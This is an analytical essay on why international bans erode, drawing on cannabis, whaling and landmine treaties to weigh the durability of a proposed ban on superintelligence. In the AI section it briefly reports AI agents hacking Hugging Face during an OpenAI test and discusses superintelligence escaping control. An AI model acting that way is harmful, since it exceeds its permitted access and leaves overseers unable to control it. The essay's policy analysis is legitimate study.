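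Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann, in *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), distinguish two kinds of dispute between states over a norm. Disputes about how to apply the norm, such as whether it covers a certain case, can leave it intact or even strengthen it, because both sides accept the norm and may clarify it by arguing. Disputes about validity, in which a state denies that the norm is right at all, endanger it.

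The dispute over research whaling was about how to apply the moratorium, and it strengthened the moratorium, as the theory expects. The court clarified what counts as research, and Japan cut its catch. But Japan also disputed the moratorium's validity, arguing that many depleted stocks had recovered. As the argument from depletion weakened, campaigners' other long-standing argument, that killing such intelligent animals is wrong, mattered more. The ban therefore gained moral weight in Britain and Australia but lost it in Japan, where few people had ever accepted the ethical argument. The zero catch limit remains in place despite these doubts because changing it requires a three-quarters majority.

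Cannabis is harder for the theory to explain. No government has led a campaign to strike the medical limit from the Single Convention. The American and Uruguayan defences both concern how the treaty applies, and even Canada, which admitted its breach, said it shared the treaty's goals. By the theory's standard these are mild challenges, but they accompanied the largest loss of compliance in any of the cases. Governments have good reason to present a disagreement with a rule as one about its scope, because this avoids a fight over the treaty. A state's licensing decisions at home are better evidence of whether it still believes in the ban than its diplomats' statements in Vienna.

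Ryder McKeown's *Norm Regress* (2009) argues that a powerful state can reverse a norm's rise by challenging it. In this account, the norm first weakens at home, then other states begin to doubt it, and it may eventually die. McKeown's example is the United States after the attacks of September 2001, when officials first reinterpreted the ban on torture in secret and later defended harsh interrogation in public.

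The United States was the drug regime's most powerful sponsor, but by 2014 it was asking other governments to tolerate differences in drug policy. Voters in two states had started this revision, and the federal government adjusted to it, whereas American officials had started the revision on torture themselves. Uruguay did not take the idea of legalization from those votes, because its president had proposed it five months earlier. The American change mainly made it safer for other governments to act.

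This also helps to explain why the moratorium has lasted. Japan has persistently tried to change the whaling ban, but it never sponsored it. The governments that did, including the American, British and Australian ones, still defend the ban and face little pressure from their own voters to stop.

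## When one exit leads to others

After American voters began legalizing cannabis, other governments found it safer to do the same, and several did. Bolivia's reservation on coca and Japan's exit from the IWC drew no followers. Whether a defection spreads depends partly on who defects first, but more on how many other governments want the same thing and how the first departure affects them.

### A model of thresholds

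The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the basic logic in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using a riot as his main example. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the number of others who must join in before that person does. A hothead's threshold is zero, while a cautious person's may be fifty.

A state's threshold is the number of other states that must leave a ban before it leaves too. A state has reason to leave when *G* > *p* × *C* + *M*, meaning that its gain from defecting exceeds the expected penalty plus the value of membership. Each exit tends to lower *p*, the probability of punishment, because governments that let the first offender go will find it awkward to punish the next one. It may also lower *M*, since a treaty with fewer members offers less to those who remain. A state reaches its threshold when enough others have left to bring *p* × *C* + *M* below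 *G*, which never happens if it has nothing to gain from the activity.

Suppose ten states, A to J, belong to a ban. The table gives each state's threshold in two versions of the group, which differ only in how cautious state C is.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | States that leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C waits for two exits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
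| C waits for three exits | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

If C waits for two exits, A leaves unprompted, B follows, C follows them both, and the exits continue until no members remain. If C waits for three, A and B still leave, but the exits stop there because C and D both need a third departure and everyone else needs more. The average threshold is 4.5 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, so a diplomat who had sounded out all ten governments beforehand would have found almost no difference between the two.

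C and D could still restart the run by agreeing to leave on the same day, since each could then count the other as the third departure. With four states gone, E would follow, and then the rest.

The model unrealistically gives every exit the same weight. American tolerance of legal cannabis mattered more than a small country's would have. No one can observe a government's threshold before it acts, so it is also easy to make the model fit afterwards.

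### Why cannabis spread and the others did not

Almost every country has cannabis users, and many have voters and politicians who want the drug to be legal, so plenty of governments had something to gain from legalizing it. Uruguay legalized cannabis without facing sanctions, which lowered the expected penalty for countries that did so later.

Few governments shared Bolivia's interest in coca, and the neighbours most likely to follow its exit already allowed traditional use at home. Even fewer had reason to follow Japan when it left the whaling commission in 2019. The only other countries with commercial whalers were Norway and Iceland, and both already had a legal exemption. Most of the governments that voted with Japan had no whaling fleet.

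Hardly any other countries were left to follow Bolivia and Japan out, so their isolation is weak evidence that the rules they escaped were strong.

### Studies of diffusion

State lotteries are a classic case in political scientists' research on how laws spread between American states. *State Lottery Adoptions as Policy Innovations* (1990), by Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry, found that a state was more likely to adopt a lottery when more of its neighbours had one. A likely reason is that residents were crossing the border to buy tickets, so the revenue went to the neighbouring state.

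Cannabis gives states the same incentive, but not all of them respond to it the same way. New Hampshire, which started the first modern state lottery in 1964, has not legalized recreational cannabis, even though it is legal in all the state's land neighbors (Maine, Vermont, Massachusetts and Quebec).

In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Craig Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed that much of the evidence scholars accept for diffusion could come from governments that act alone, each learning only from its own experience. Similar governments facing the same problem will pass similar laws at about the same time, even if none of them is watching the others. This may be true of much of American cannabis legalization, because opinion was changing across the country and did not change faster in states bordering those that had legalized.

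The evidence of contagion is a little stronger for international bodies. For *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas compiled about 200 withdrawals from 493 intergovernmental organizations since 1945. They found that contagion from other members' departures and differences in what governments wanted from the organization contributed to these exits, but that nationalism generally did not drive them.

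A run of exits can also stop halfway. In October 2016 Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia all announced that they would leave the International Criminal Court, and many observers expected a wave of African departures. The Gambia then elected a new president, who cancelled its withdrawal. South Africa revoked its notice after one of its courts ruled that the government needed parliament's approval. Of the three, only Burundi left. Domestic politics and a court ruling stopped the other two exits before they could add to the number that might have prompted more states to leave.

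### Five exits from the mine treaty

The clearest recent case concerns anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer these weapons "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (ICBL-CMC, 2025), the yearly report of the campaign against mines and cluster munitions. The United States, China and Russia never joined.

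Russia's western neighbours joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, though some joined late (Delval and Rogers 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Five of them then left within two months of one another.

| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
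| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

On 6 March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave the convention on cluster munitions. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty as well. They argued that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in the weapons they might use. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, announced on 1 April that his government would follow. He said that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted more ways to prepare for changes in its security.

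Some of these countries' armed forces had recently seen no need to withdraw. Latvia's reviewed the question in January 2024 and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that modern weapons could do the job as well or better, and that guarding minefields around the clock would take a lot of people. In December 2024 the head of Estonia's forces, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee there was "currently no need" to leave. The Finnish Defence Forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

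The ministers made their joint recommendation three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so the invasion alone cannot explain the timing. *Från umbärlig till nödvändig* ("From dispensable to necessary"), a report by the Swedish defence research agency (FOI), examines the Finnish decision. It gives most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics, based on the fighting in Ukraine, but also lists political shifts in the United States and Finland, and Finland's demography and economy. The political shift in the United States fits the timing best, since Donald Trump had returned to office two months before the recommendation.

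### Contagion or a common threat?

All five states border Russia, so they might have left for the same reason without influencing one another. But the joint recommendation suggests some influence. Four governments announced their intention on the same day, as C and D could have done in the example, so none had to be the first to break with a humanitarian treaty. Finland announced its intention two weeks later, but its debate had begun independently. By November 2024, four months before its neighbours' recommendation, a group of Finnish lawmakers and former officials had launched an initiative for withdrawal.

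Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. The border therefore made exit likely, not certain. Norway expressed concern about the five departures and later objected formally to Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty. It probably values membership more than Poland or Latvia did, because negotiators adopted the text in Oslo and Norway is a big supporter of mine clearance.

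There has been no series of exits outside the region. Lebanon joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, after years of citing its security situation as an obstacle, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon joins mine ban treaty* (2026). Mines Action Canada points out that Israel and Hezbollah were still fighting on Lebanese territory at the time. Lebanon has experienced mines mainly as a danger to its own people, and UN peacekeepers estimated in 2023 that contamination affected at least 200,000 of them.

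The five departures and Lebanon's entry left the treaty with 162 members, down from 166. The loss was proportionally larger in the EU, where all 27 countries were members in 2025 and 22 are now.

The exits have nevertheless changed the position of some states that stayed. Sweden interprets the treaty strictly, and its soldiers may not plan or operate alongside anti-personnel mines, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026). NATO's plans may require Swedish troops to help defend Finland, which expects to have its mines fully in service by the end of 2027. Each exit by an ally makes membership more awkward for Sweden and brings it closer to leaving, even if Swedish opinion of the treaty doesn't change. Sweden could instead relax its interpretation, which would weaken the treaty but keep Sweden in it.

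Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* new threats that governments will buy cluster munitions, so the related treaty banning them is also under pressure.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not leave the same way. A withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty takes effect after six months, but a state that is at war when the period ends remains bound until the war is over. On 18 July 2025 Ukraine therefore told the UN that it had suspended the treaty's operation as of the day before. According to a Ukrainian bill, the suspension would last until the end of the war with Russia. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports the Ukrainian foreign ministry's view that Russia's mass use of mines has created an "asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

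Ukraine's legal case is based on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in narrow cases releases a state from a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Ukraine argues that it joined the mine treaty relying on the security assurances that Russia, Britain and the United States gave it in 1994.

ICBL-CMC replies that Article 73 of the same convention prevents Article 62 from applying in wartime. This overstates Article 73, which only leaves open any questions that arise from the outbreak of hostilities. ICBL-CMC argues much more convincingly that a ban on a weapon of war that applies "under any circumstances" is meant for wartime, and that Ukraine knew this when it joined. The drafters of a mine ban very likely foresaw war, even one as bad as this.

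The other members agreed, affirming at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation", according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, Norway and Colombia had filed objections with the UN. The members asked only that Ukraine keep talking to them.

By then Ukraine was probably breaking the ban. It had missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its old stocks, and in late 2024 the United States had announced deliveries of new mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that *Landmine Monitor 2026* found Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines. Like Canada with cannabis, Ukraine is still a member of a treaty that its own law contradicts, but Canada admitted the breach and Ukraine claims a legal right.

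### Regret and no penalty

The five withdrawing states had voted every year for the UN resolution that promotes the treaty, and had condemned Russia's use of mines. Like many of the arguments over cannabis, their argument was about their own situation, and they did not claim that the ban was wrong in general. They promised to respect the laws of war and to keep supporting mine clearance.

The UN secretary-general, the International Committee of the Red Cross, at least 22 member states and 101 Nobel laureates criticized the withdrawals, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition against them. ICBL-CMC nonetheless calls the public reaction of other member states "relatively muted". The Geneva meeting noted the withdrawals "with regret" and acknowledged that the five states were exercising their national sovereignty. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand,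 speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this wording was too weak.

No government is known to have proposed a penalty. The treaty provides none for a lawful exit, and most critics with leverage over Poland or Finland are their allies against Russia.

On 2 December 2025, during the Geneva meeting, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, withdrew his country's 2022 policy restricting the use of mines. American commanders may now decide where to use self-deactivating mines, which the treaty also bans. The United States never joined the treaty, but it had come close to observing the ban for years, so the norm weakened among non-members as well.

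### Why fear worked faster than profit

The three Baltic states gave notice 101 days after their ministers recommended withdrawal, and all five countries had left the treaty within a year of that recommendation. Canada legalized cannabis six years after the first American votes to do so. Japan left the IWC 37 years after it objected to the moratorium.

Part of the explanation is how much these governments feared losing. A government that expects an invasion may think that staying in the treaty risks the country, while one that postpones legal cannabis for a year loses only a year's tax, which is small compared with its budget. Even a small chance of war can outweigh a treaty's benefits if mines would help in that war, although the Latvian and Estonian commanders had doubted that mines would help much.

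Under the treaty's withdrawal rule, a state cannot leave once it is at war, so a government that might want mines has to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine's neighbours saw that it had waited too long. The rule is meant to keep members in the treaty when they are most tempted to use mines, but it probably led some to leave early.

Leaving the mine treaty was also easier in domestic politics than legalizing cannabis. Cannabis divides parties and voters, and legalization usually has organized opponents. Finland's parliament approved the treaty exit by 157 votes to 18.

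Money was hardly a motive for leaving the landmine ban, and mattered mainly as a cost. Finland plans to buy a million mines for about €100 million, according to the Moscow Times' Russian service, which cites the Finnish broadcaster Yle. Poland and Lithuania plan to produce their own, and their factories may give a few companies a reason to oppose a return to the ban, much as cannabis sellers defend legalization. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines threatens to reverse decades of humanitarian progress* (Overton, 2026) warns of the danger to civilians.

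### Thailand's retreat

Countries can also reverse a defection. Thailand took the cannabis plant off its list of narcotics in June 2022, at the urging of the health minister, Anutin Charnvirakul, whose party had campaigned on it. The government said it meant to promote medical use and farmers' incomes. But parliament never passed a law to regulate the trade, so Thailand in effect created one of the most open markets in the world without deciding to. Thousands of shops opened and sold cannabis to anyone old enough to buy it, including tourists.

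In June 2025, days after Anutin's party left the governing coalition, the health minister, Somsak Thepsutin, signed an order that limited sales of cannabis flower to people with a prescription. On paper, this returned Thailand to the medical use that Article 4(c) permits.

Foreign pressure seems to have had little to do with Thailand's reversal. Many Thais disliked the unregulated shops, and the party that had protected them was out of government. The reversal was possible because the market depended on a ministry's regulation, which another minister could change in a day. Canada and Uruguay would have to pass new statutes to close their shops.

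Thailand is therefore an exception to the pattern in which a legal industry protects itself. Its many shops earned real money, but they had no licensing system comparable to Canada's and did not bring the state much tax revenue. The retreat may not last, because Anutin became prime minister in September 2025 and the order did not return cannabis to the list of narcotics.

### Staying in the drug treaties

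Almost every country still belongs to the Single Convention, including all those that have legalized cannabis, partly because a state that left would lose the lawful trade in morphine and help from foreign police. The mine treaty gives a well-armed country like Finland far fewer such benefits. Its main benefit is a world with fewer mines, which non-members also enjoy, so a country that leaves keeps most of it.

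Near-universal membership keeps governments in a forum where they might agree on repairs, though it does not stop erosion. In March 2025 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted to set up a panel of 19 independent experts to review the drug control system and recommend improvements. Colombia led the effort, and the United States, Russia and Argentina voted against it. The Commission, the UN secretary-general, the INCB and the WHO each appoint some of the experts.

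The panel can be taken as a sign that the system is weak, because governments content with it would not have asked outsiders to examine it. But Colombia had long criticized the treaties, and it chose to work through the Commission instead of leaving or openly breaking the rules. The panel is meant to make the existing treaties work better and cannot change them. As of early December 2026, it is not known to have published any recommendations. A proposal to amend Article 4(c) would face the same obstacle as Bolivia's amendment on coca.

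## What would press on an AI ban

No international ban on developing superintelligence exists, and no country is known to have passed a national one. Money, fear of rivals and shifts in public opinion would put pressure on an AI ban, as they did on the drug, whaling and mine treaties. Campaigners, companies and governments have been arguing over proposals for a ban since late 2025, and all three pressures already affect that debate.

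### From an open letter to draft laws

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and under control, and when the public strongly supports it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted more than 50,000 signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice among the first to sign.

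Like the 1982 whaling moratorium, this ban would be a pause that depends on evidence. Whaling scientists finished their method for setting catch limits in 1992, but many governments still refused to allow any catch, and Japan accused those governments of bad faith. The same complaint would not quite apply to the Statement, because scientific agreement alone would not end the ban. But the Statement sets no test for either condition and names no one to judge whether it has been met, so governments could argue for years over whether a consensus was broad enough.

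A month later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty. Its members would have to prevent the development of superintelligence on their territory. They would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer, since nobody can tell in advance how much more progress it would take.

In September 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the British parliament, introduced a bill to prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. More than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government called the bill the wrong approach, and a backbencher's bill rarely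 becomes law without government help.

The American proposal goes further. Sanders, an independent senator, and Casar, a Democratic congressman, say in their summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and set prison terms of up to 20 years. It would also commit the United States to seeking agreements that prevent superintelligence everywhere. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improves its chances from January 2027, but President Trump could still veto it.

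The bill's definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one. It covers any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The bill also outlaws systems with any of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors had said today's models can automate research, so their bill would seem to outlaw products already on sale.

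This objection comes from a libertarian magazine that dislikes most regulation, but the coca case makes it hard to dismiss. The Single Convention ran into trouble in Bolivia because it banned something many people there already did and considered harmless. A ban that covered AI tools in daily use would start with the same weakness. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, and he thinks some Republicans might support it.

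Most governments that want restraint have asked for less than a ban. At the UN in September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that humans must keep control of AI, according to *Statement*, FLI's response to that week's speeches (Aguirre 2026).

| Position in late 2026 | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Prohibit superintelligence | FLI and the Statement's signatories, Sanders and Casar, Sobel and his supporters, some staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
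| Keep AI under human control, with no ban | The 22 governments, Xi Jinping |
| Cooperate on testing standards and disclose incidents | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face |
| No global rules | Donald Trump |

### Companies that are rich before any ban

Legal cannabis companies appeared only after the first states had changed their laws, whereas AI companies are already legal and rich. In February 2026 Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft told investors to expect combined capital spending of about $650 billion that year, most of it on data centres and chips. That is 24 times what Americans spent on legal cannabis in 2025. OpenAI alone was close to matching that cannabis spending, with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, according to its finance chief, Sarah Friar.

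Some of the money goes into politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favor strict AI rules. A medical cannabis company spent more than that on one ballot measure in Florida and lost, so the fund's size is a poor guide to what it will achieve.

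Money on this scale may well prevent a ban or narrow it during drafting. If a ban passed anyway, AI companies would keep their revenue, because a prohibition on superintelligence need not cover the products they sell now. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, took away most of the whalers' income, and by the 1990s Japan's main whaling company was in debt. AI companies could press for exceptions year after year. They might ask for permits to study dangerous systems to make them safe, a more respectable request than Japan's research whaling and harder for a regulator to refuse.

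Income from lawful products also gives a company something to lose. Fear of such a loss made Japan's fishing firms rein in the whalers in 1984. FLI relies on the same fear when it demands that governments exclude companies from their markets for failing basic safety requirements. But the threat works only if a company values its present sales above what it hopes to earn from superintelligence. Companies that spend far more on data centres than they earn from AI presumably hope to earn a great deal from it.

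The industry is divided, however. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, endorsed the American bill in statements quoted by Cappelletti, and Scholz thinks the "most likely outcome" of the current path is an existential catastrophe. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council in September and asked only for international cooperation, which would leave them free to keep building.

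### The United States and China

Governments want the most capable AI because they expect it to matter in war, which is a stronger motive than tax revenue. In his speech to the UN on 22 September, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Two days later he hosted China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House, and they agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

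The two governments also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which covers AI in general because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean the whole technology. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Trump's use of the term could also get in the way of a ban, because negotiators would struggle to outlaw superintelligence while the American government uses the word for all AI.

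In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and China would keep competing while working together to reduce risks, including by sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for safety coordination and human control, and Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The two countries' disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

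Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Countries give up little by making such a promise, because it limits how their armies use AI but not what AI they build.

The mine treaty suggests that such promises may not hold when a country feels threatened. Finland left the treaty eight months before it helped to lead the declaration on human control. If superintelligence gave its owner what its promoters expect, a frightened government would value it far more than mines.

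### Voters who want restraint

Public opinion would at first favor an AI ban. In FLI's own poll of October 2025, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and 5% supported fast, unregulated development (quoted in a reader's comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence*, 2025). In October 2026, over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). Common Dreams, an outlet politically aligned with the sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill, reported a poll in which 68% of voters supported the bill (*68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 2026).

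Polls by organizations with no stake in the bill point the same way but less strongly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a survey by the research centre AP-NORC in which eight in ten Americans wanted their government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. In the same survey, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and few trusted either party to manage it (Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026)). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* describes a September poll in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. That is compatible with a ban limited to superintelligence, but hard to reconcile with the public's supposed support for a pause on all advanced AI.

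The change in opinion on cannabis is a reason to discount these majorities. In 1969, 84% of Americans wanted marijuana to be illegal, a larger share than now supports any version of an AI ban. By 2025 only 33% wanted it to be illegal, mostly because people had changed their minds. Opinion on AI is about as likely to change, since nearly everyone will have first-hand experience of the products, and a medical breakthrough could increase support for AI as patients did for cannabis. Support for a ban could also grow. In the summer of 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test, and in September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling".

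Nearly all of these polls are American. Chinese voters cannot replace their government over AI policy, and Uruguay and Japan made their decisions without waiting for clear public demand. Public opinion could more easily bring the United States into a ban than keep every other necessary state in one.

### When one defector is enough

The drug regime has survived cannabis legalization in Uruguay, Canada and 24 American states. A legal cannabis shop in Montevideo does little harm in Paraguay, and the ban on heroin has not weakened. Norway kills several hundred whales a year, but the moratorium still protects the others. In both regimes the damage grows roughly in proportion to the number of states that defect, so a ban that most states keep still prevents most of the harm.

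A ban on superintelligence could fail because of a single country. If that country built such a system and lost control of it, the consequences would reach other countries. If it kept control, it might gain so large an advantage in weapons, science and industry that the others' restraint would have been for nothing. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. The usual example is disease eradication, because one country that still has the disease can reinfect the rest.

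People disagree about how closely AI fits that description. Someone who thinks that advanced AI will spread its benefits and harms gradually, and that no country will pull decisively ahead, can expect an AI ban to tolerate defectors much as the drug treaties do, but would also see less need for a ban. The opposite belief, that the effects could come suddenly and put one country decisively ahead, makes people want to prohibit superintelligence but also makes the prohibition fragile.

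A country that left the ban would also need chips, electricity, engineers and time to build the banned system, and other governments could use that time to respond. That time may be getting shorter, though. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason. A country that had kept its most capable models when it joined the ban might need less time than it would today.

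### Twenty years at 1%

A simple calculation gives an idea of the difficulty. Call a state essential if it could build superintelligence by itself, so that its departure alone could defeat the ban. Suppose that there are *n* essential states, that each has a chance *p* of leaving in any year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that none leaves in *t* years is

(1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*)

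If a ban depends on five essential states, and each could leave in any year, there are 100 chances for a state to leave over 20 years. If the probability *p* of leaving is 1% each time, the ban has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of surviving. If *p* is 0.2%, that chance rises to about 82%.

| Essential states | Years | No exit if each has a 1% yearly chance | No exit if each has a 0.2% yearly chance |
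|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 78% | 95% |
| 2 | 20 | 67% | 92% |
| 5 | 20 | 37% | 82% |
| 10 | 20 | 13% | 67% |

The older treaties give a rough idea of which rate is realistic. Countries had spent a combined total of nearly 4,000 years in the mine treaty before its first five exits in 2025, which is about 0.13% a year per country. But most of those members had no wish to use mines, so the whaling convention is a better guide to states that want what a treaty forbids. Four governments kept an interest in commercial whaling after 1982, and two of them, Iceland and Japan, left the convention within 37 years. That is a little over 1% a year for each government, though the sample is so small that one different decision would have halved the rate. The other two, Norway and Russia, were exempt from the moratorium and had no reason to leave.

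The assumption that exits are independent is not literally true. If each of the mine treaty's 166 members had an independent 0.13% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of five or more exits in one year would be about three in a million. The treaty's five exits all came in one summer, under the same threat.

On paper, this kind of clustering improves the ban's odds, because one exit is enough to end the ban whether or not other states leave at the same time. If the five essential states always acted together, with a single 1% chance of leaving each year, the ban would have an 82% chance of surviving 20 years instead of 37%.

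Each state's yearly chance of leaving would not stay at 1%. In the threshold model, a state leaves after others do. With superintelligence, a government might leave because it suspects that a rival is about to leave or is already building in secret, and the rival may suspect the same of it. After twenty quiet years, the chance of an exit could rise to 30% in a single month. The number of essential states would probably also grow as chips and training methods improve. Both effects make a 37% chance of survival look too high for a ban whose members start at 1% each, though neither shows whether 1% is the right starting point.

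### Few builders, shared danger, limited time

Supporters of a ban have good replies to this arithmetic. The first is that *n*, the number of essential states, is small for AI. Police in every country have failed to stop cannabis because anyone can grow it in a cupboard, but only a few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can train the most capable AI models, and they need large data centres full of chips that few factories can make. With two essential states instead of five, the chance of lasting 20 years at a 1% rate rises from 37% to 67%. The draft treaty of November 2025 would try to keep *n* small by letting only its members own or run the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence.

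A ban is easier to monitor when it covers few actors, but they are no more willing to obey it. Only three countries kept hunting whales commercially, and they did so even though everybody knew which ships they used. If the essential states are the United States and China, nobody is strong enough to make either of them comply, the way the United States could with Japan's fishing fleet in 1984.

Fear of catastrophe might keep states in an AI ban even if no outside power could. Governments that legalize cannabis expect to gain by it, as Japan's politicians did when they left the IWC. But a government that believed superintelligence would probably escape control would expect to be among the victims, so leaving the ban would have no appeal even if nobody punished it. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, argued similarly in *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI* (2022) that racing makes no sense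 if the winner is likely to die with everyone else.

I find this the most persuasive of the replies, but it depends on governments sharing the belief. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that AI is a shared risk for the United States and China, but expected the two to keep competing. A president who thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that his own engineers will manage it, has the ordinary reasons to leave a ban. So does one who thinks the danger is real but expects somebody else to build the system anyway. Fear would therefore do most to keep governments in a ban if they also had good ways to check on one another.

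A ban may not need to be permanent, either. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for one that ends when scientists know how to proceed safely and the public agrees. If each of five essential states has a 1% chance of abandoning the ban each year, it has a 78% chance of lasting five years. At 0.2%, the chance is 95%. On this view, the ban only has to last as long as the safety research takes, so erosion after 30 years would not matter if the research took ten.

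Nobody knows how long the research would take, and pauses tend to last longer than planned. The whaling moratorium was due for review by 1990 and still stands. That has been a success for the whales, but an AI ban that lasted as long would give states many more years in which to leave, and a growing number of governments would complain, as Japan did about whaling, that the others had never meant to lift the ban.

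### Drugs, whales or missiles

Most advocates of an AI ban do not compare it to the bans on drugs or whaling. Sanders compares it to nuclear arms control, and told the Associated Press that Ronald Reagan had sat down with Mikhail Gorbachev to "work out a nuclear treaty that protected humanity". His bill's summary likens its prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The case for this comparison is strong, because superintelligence would be a strategic technology in the hands of a few powerful states, whereas drug control regulates what millions of private people grow, sell and swallow, and whaling involved a small industry with no military value.

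The nuclear record is not obviously more encouraging. The treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987 to ban their countries' ground-launched intermediate-range missiles lasted until 2019, when the United States left after accusing Russia of breaking it. North Korea announced its exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The other members stayed, partly because existing arsenals could deter one new nuclear state. An AI ban perhaps could not survive a defection this way.

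Grace makes a more hopeful comparison with potentially valuable technologies that countries have largely left alone, such as human cloning, often with little formal coordination. Cloning is a fair counterexample to the idea that somebody always builds what can be built. But a cloned child would give no army an advantage, and no company had spent hundreds of billions of dollars working toward one.

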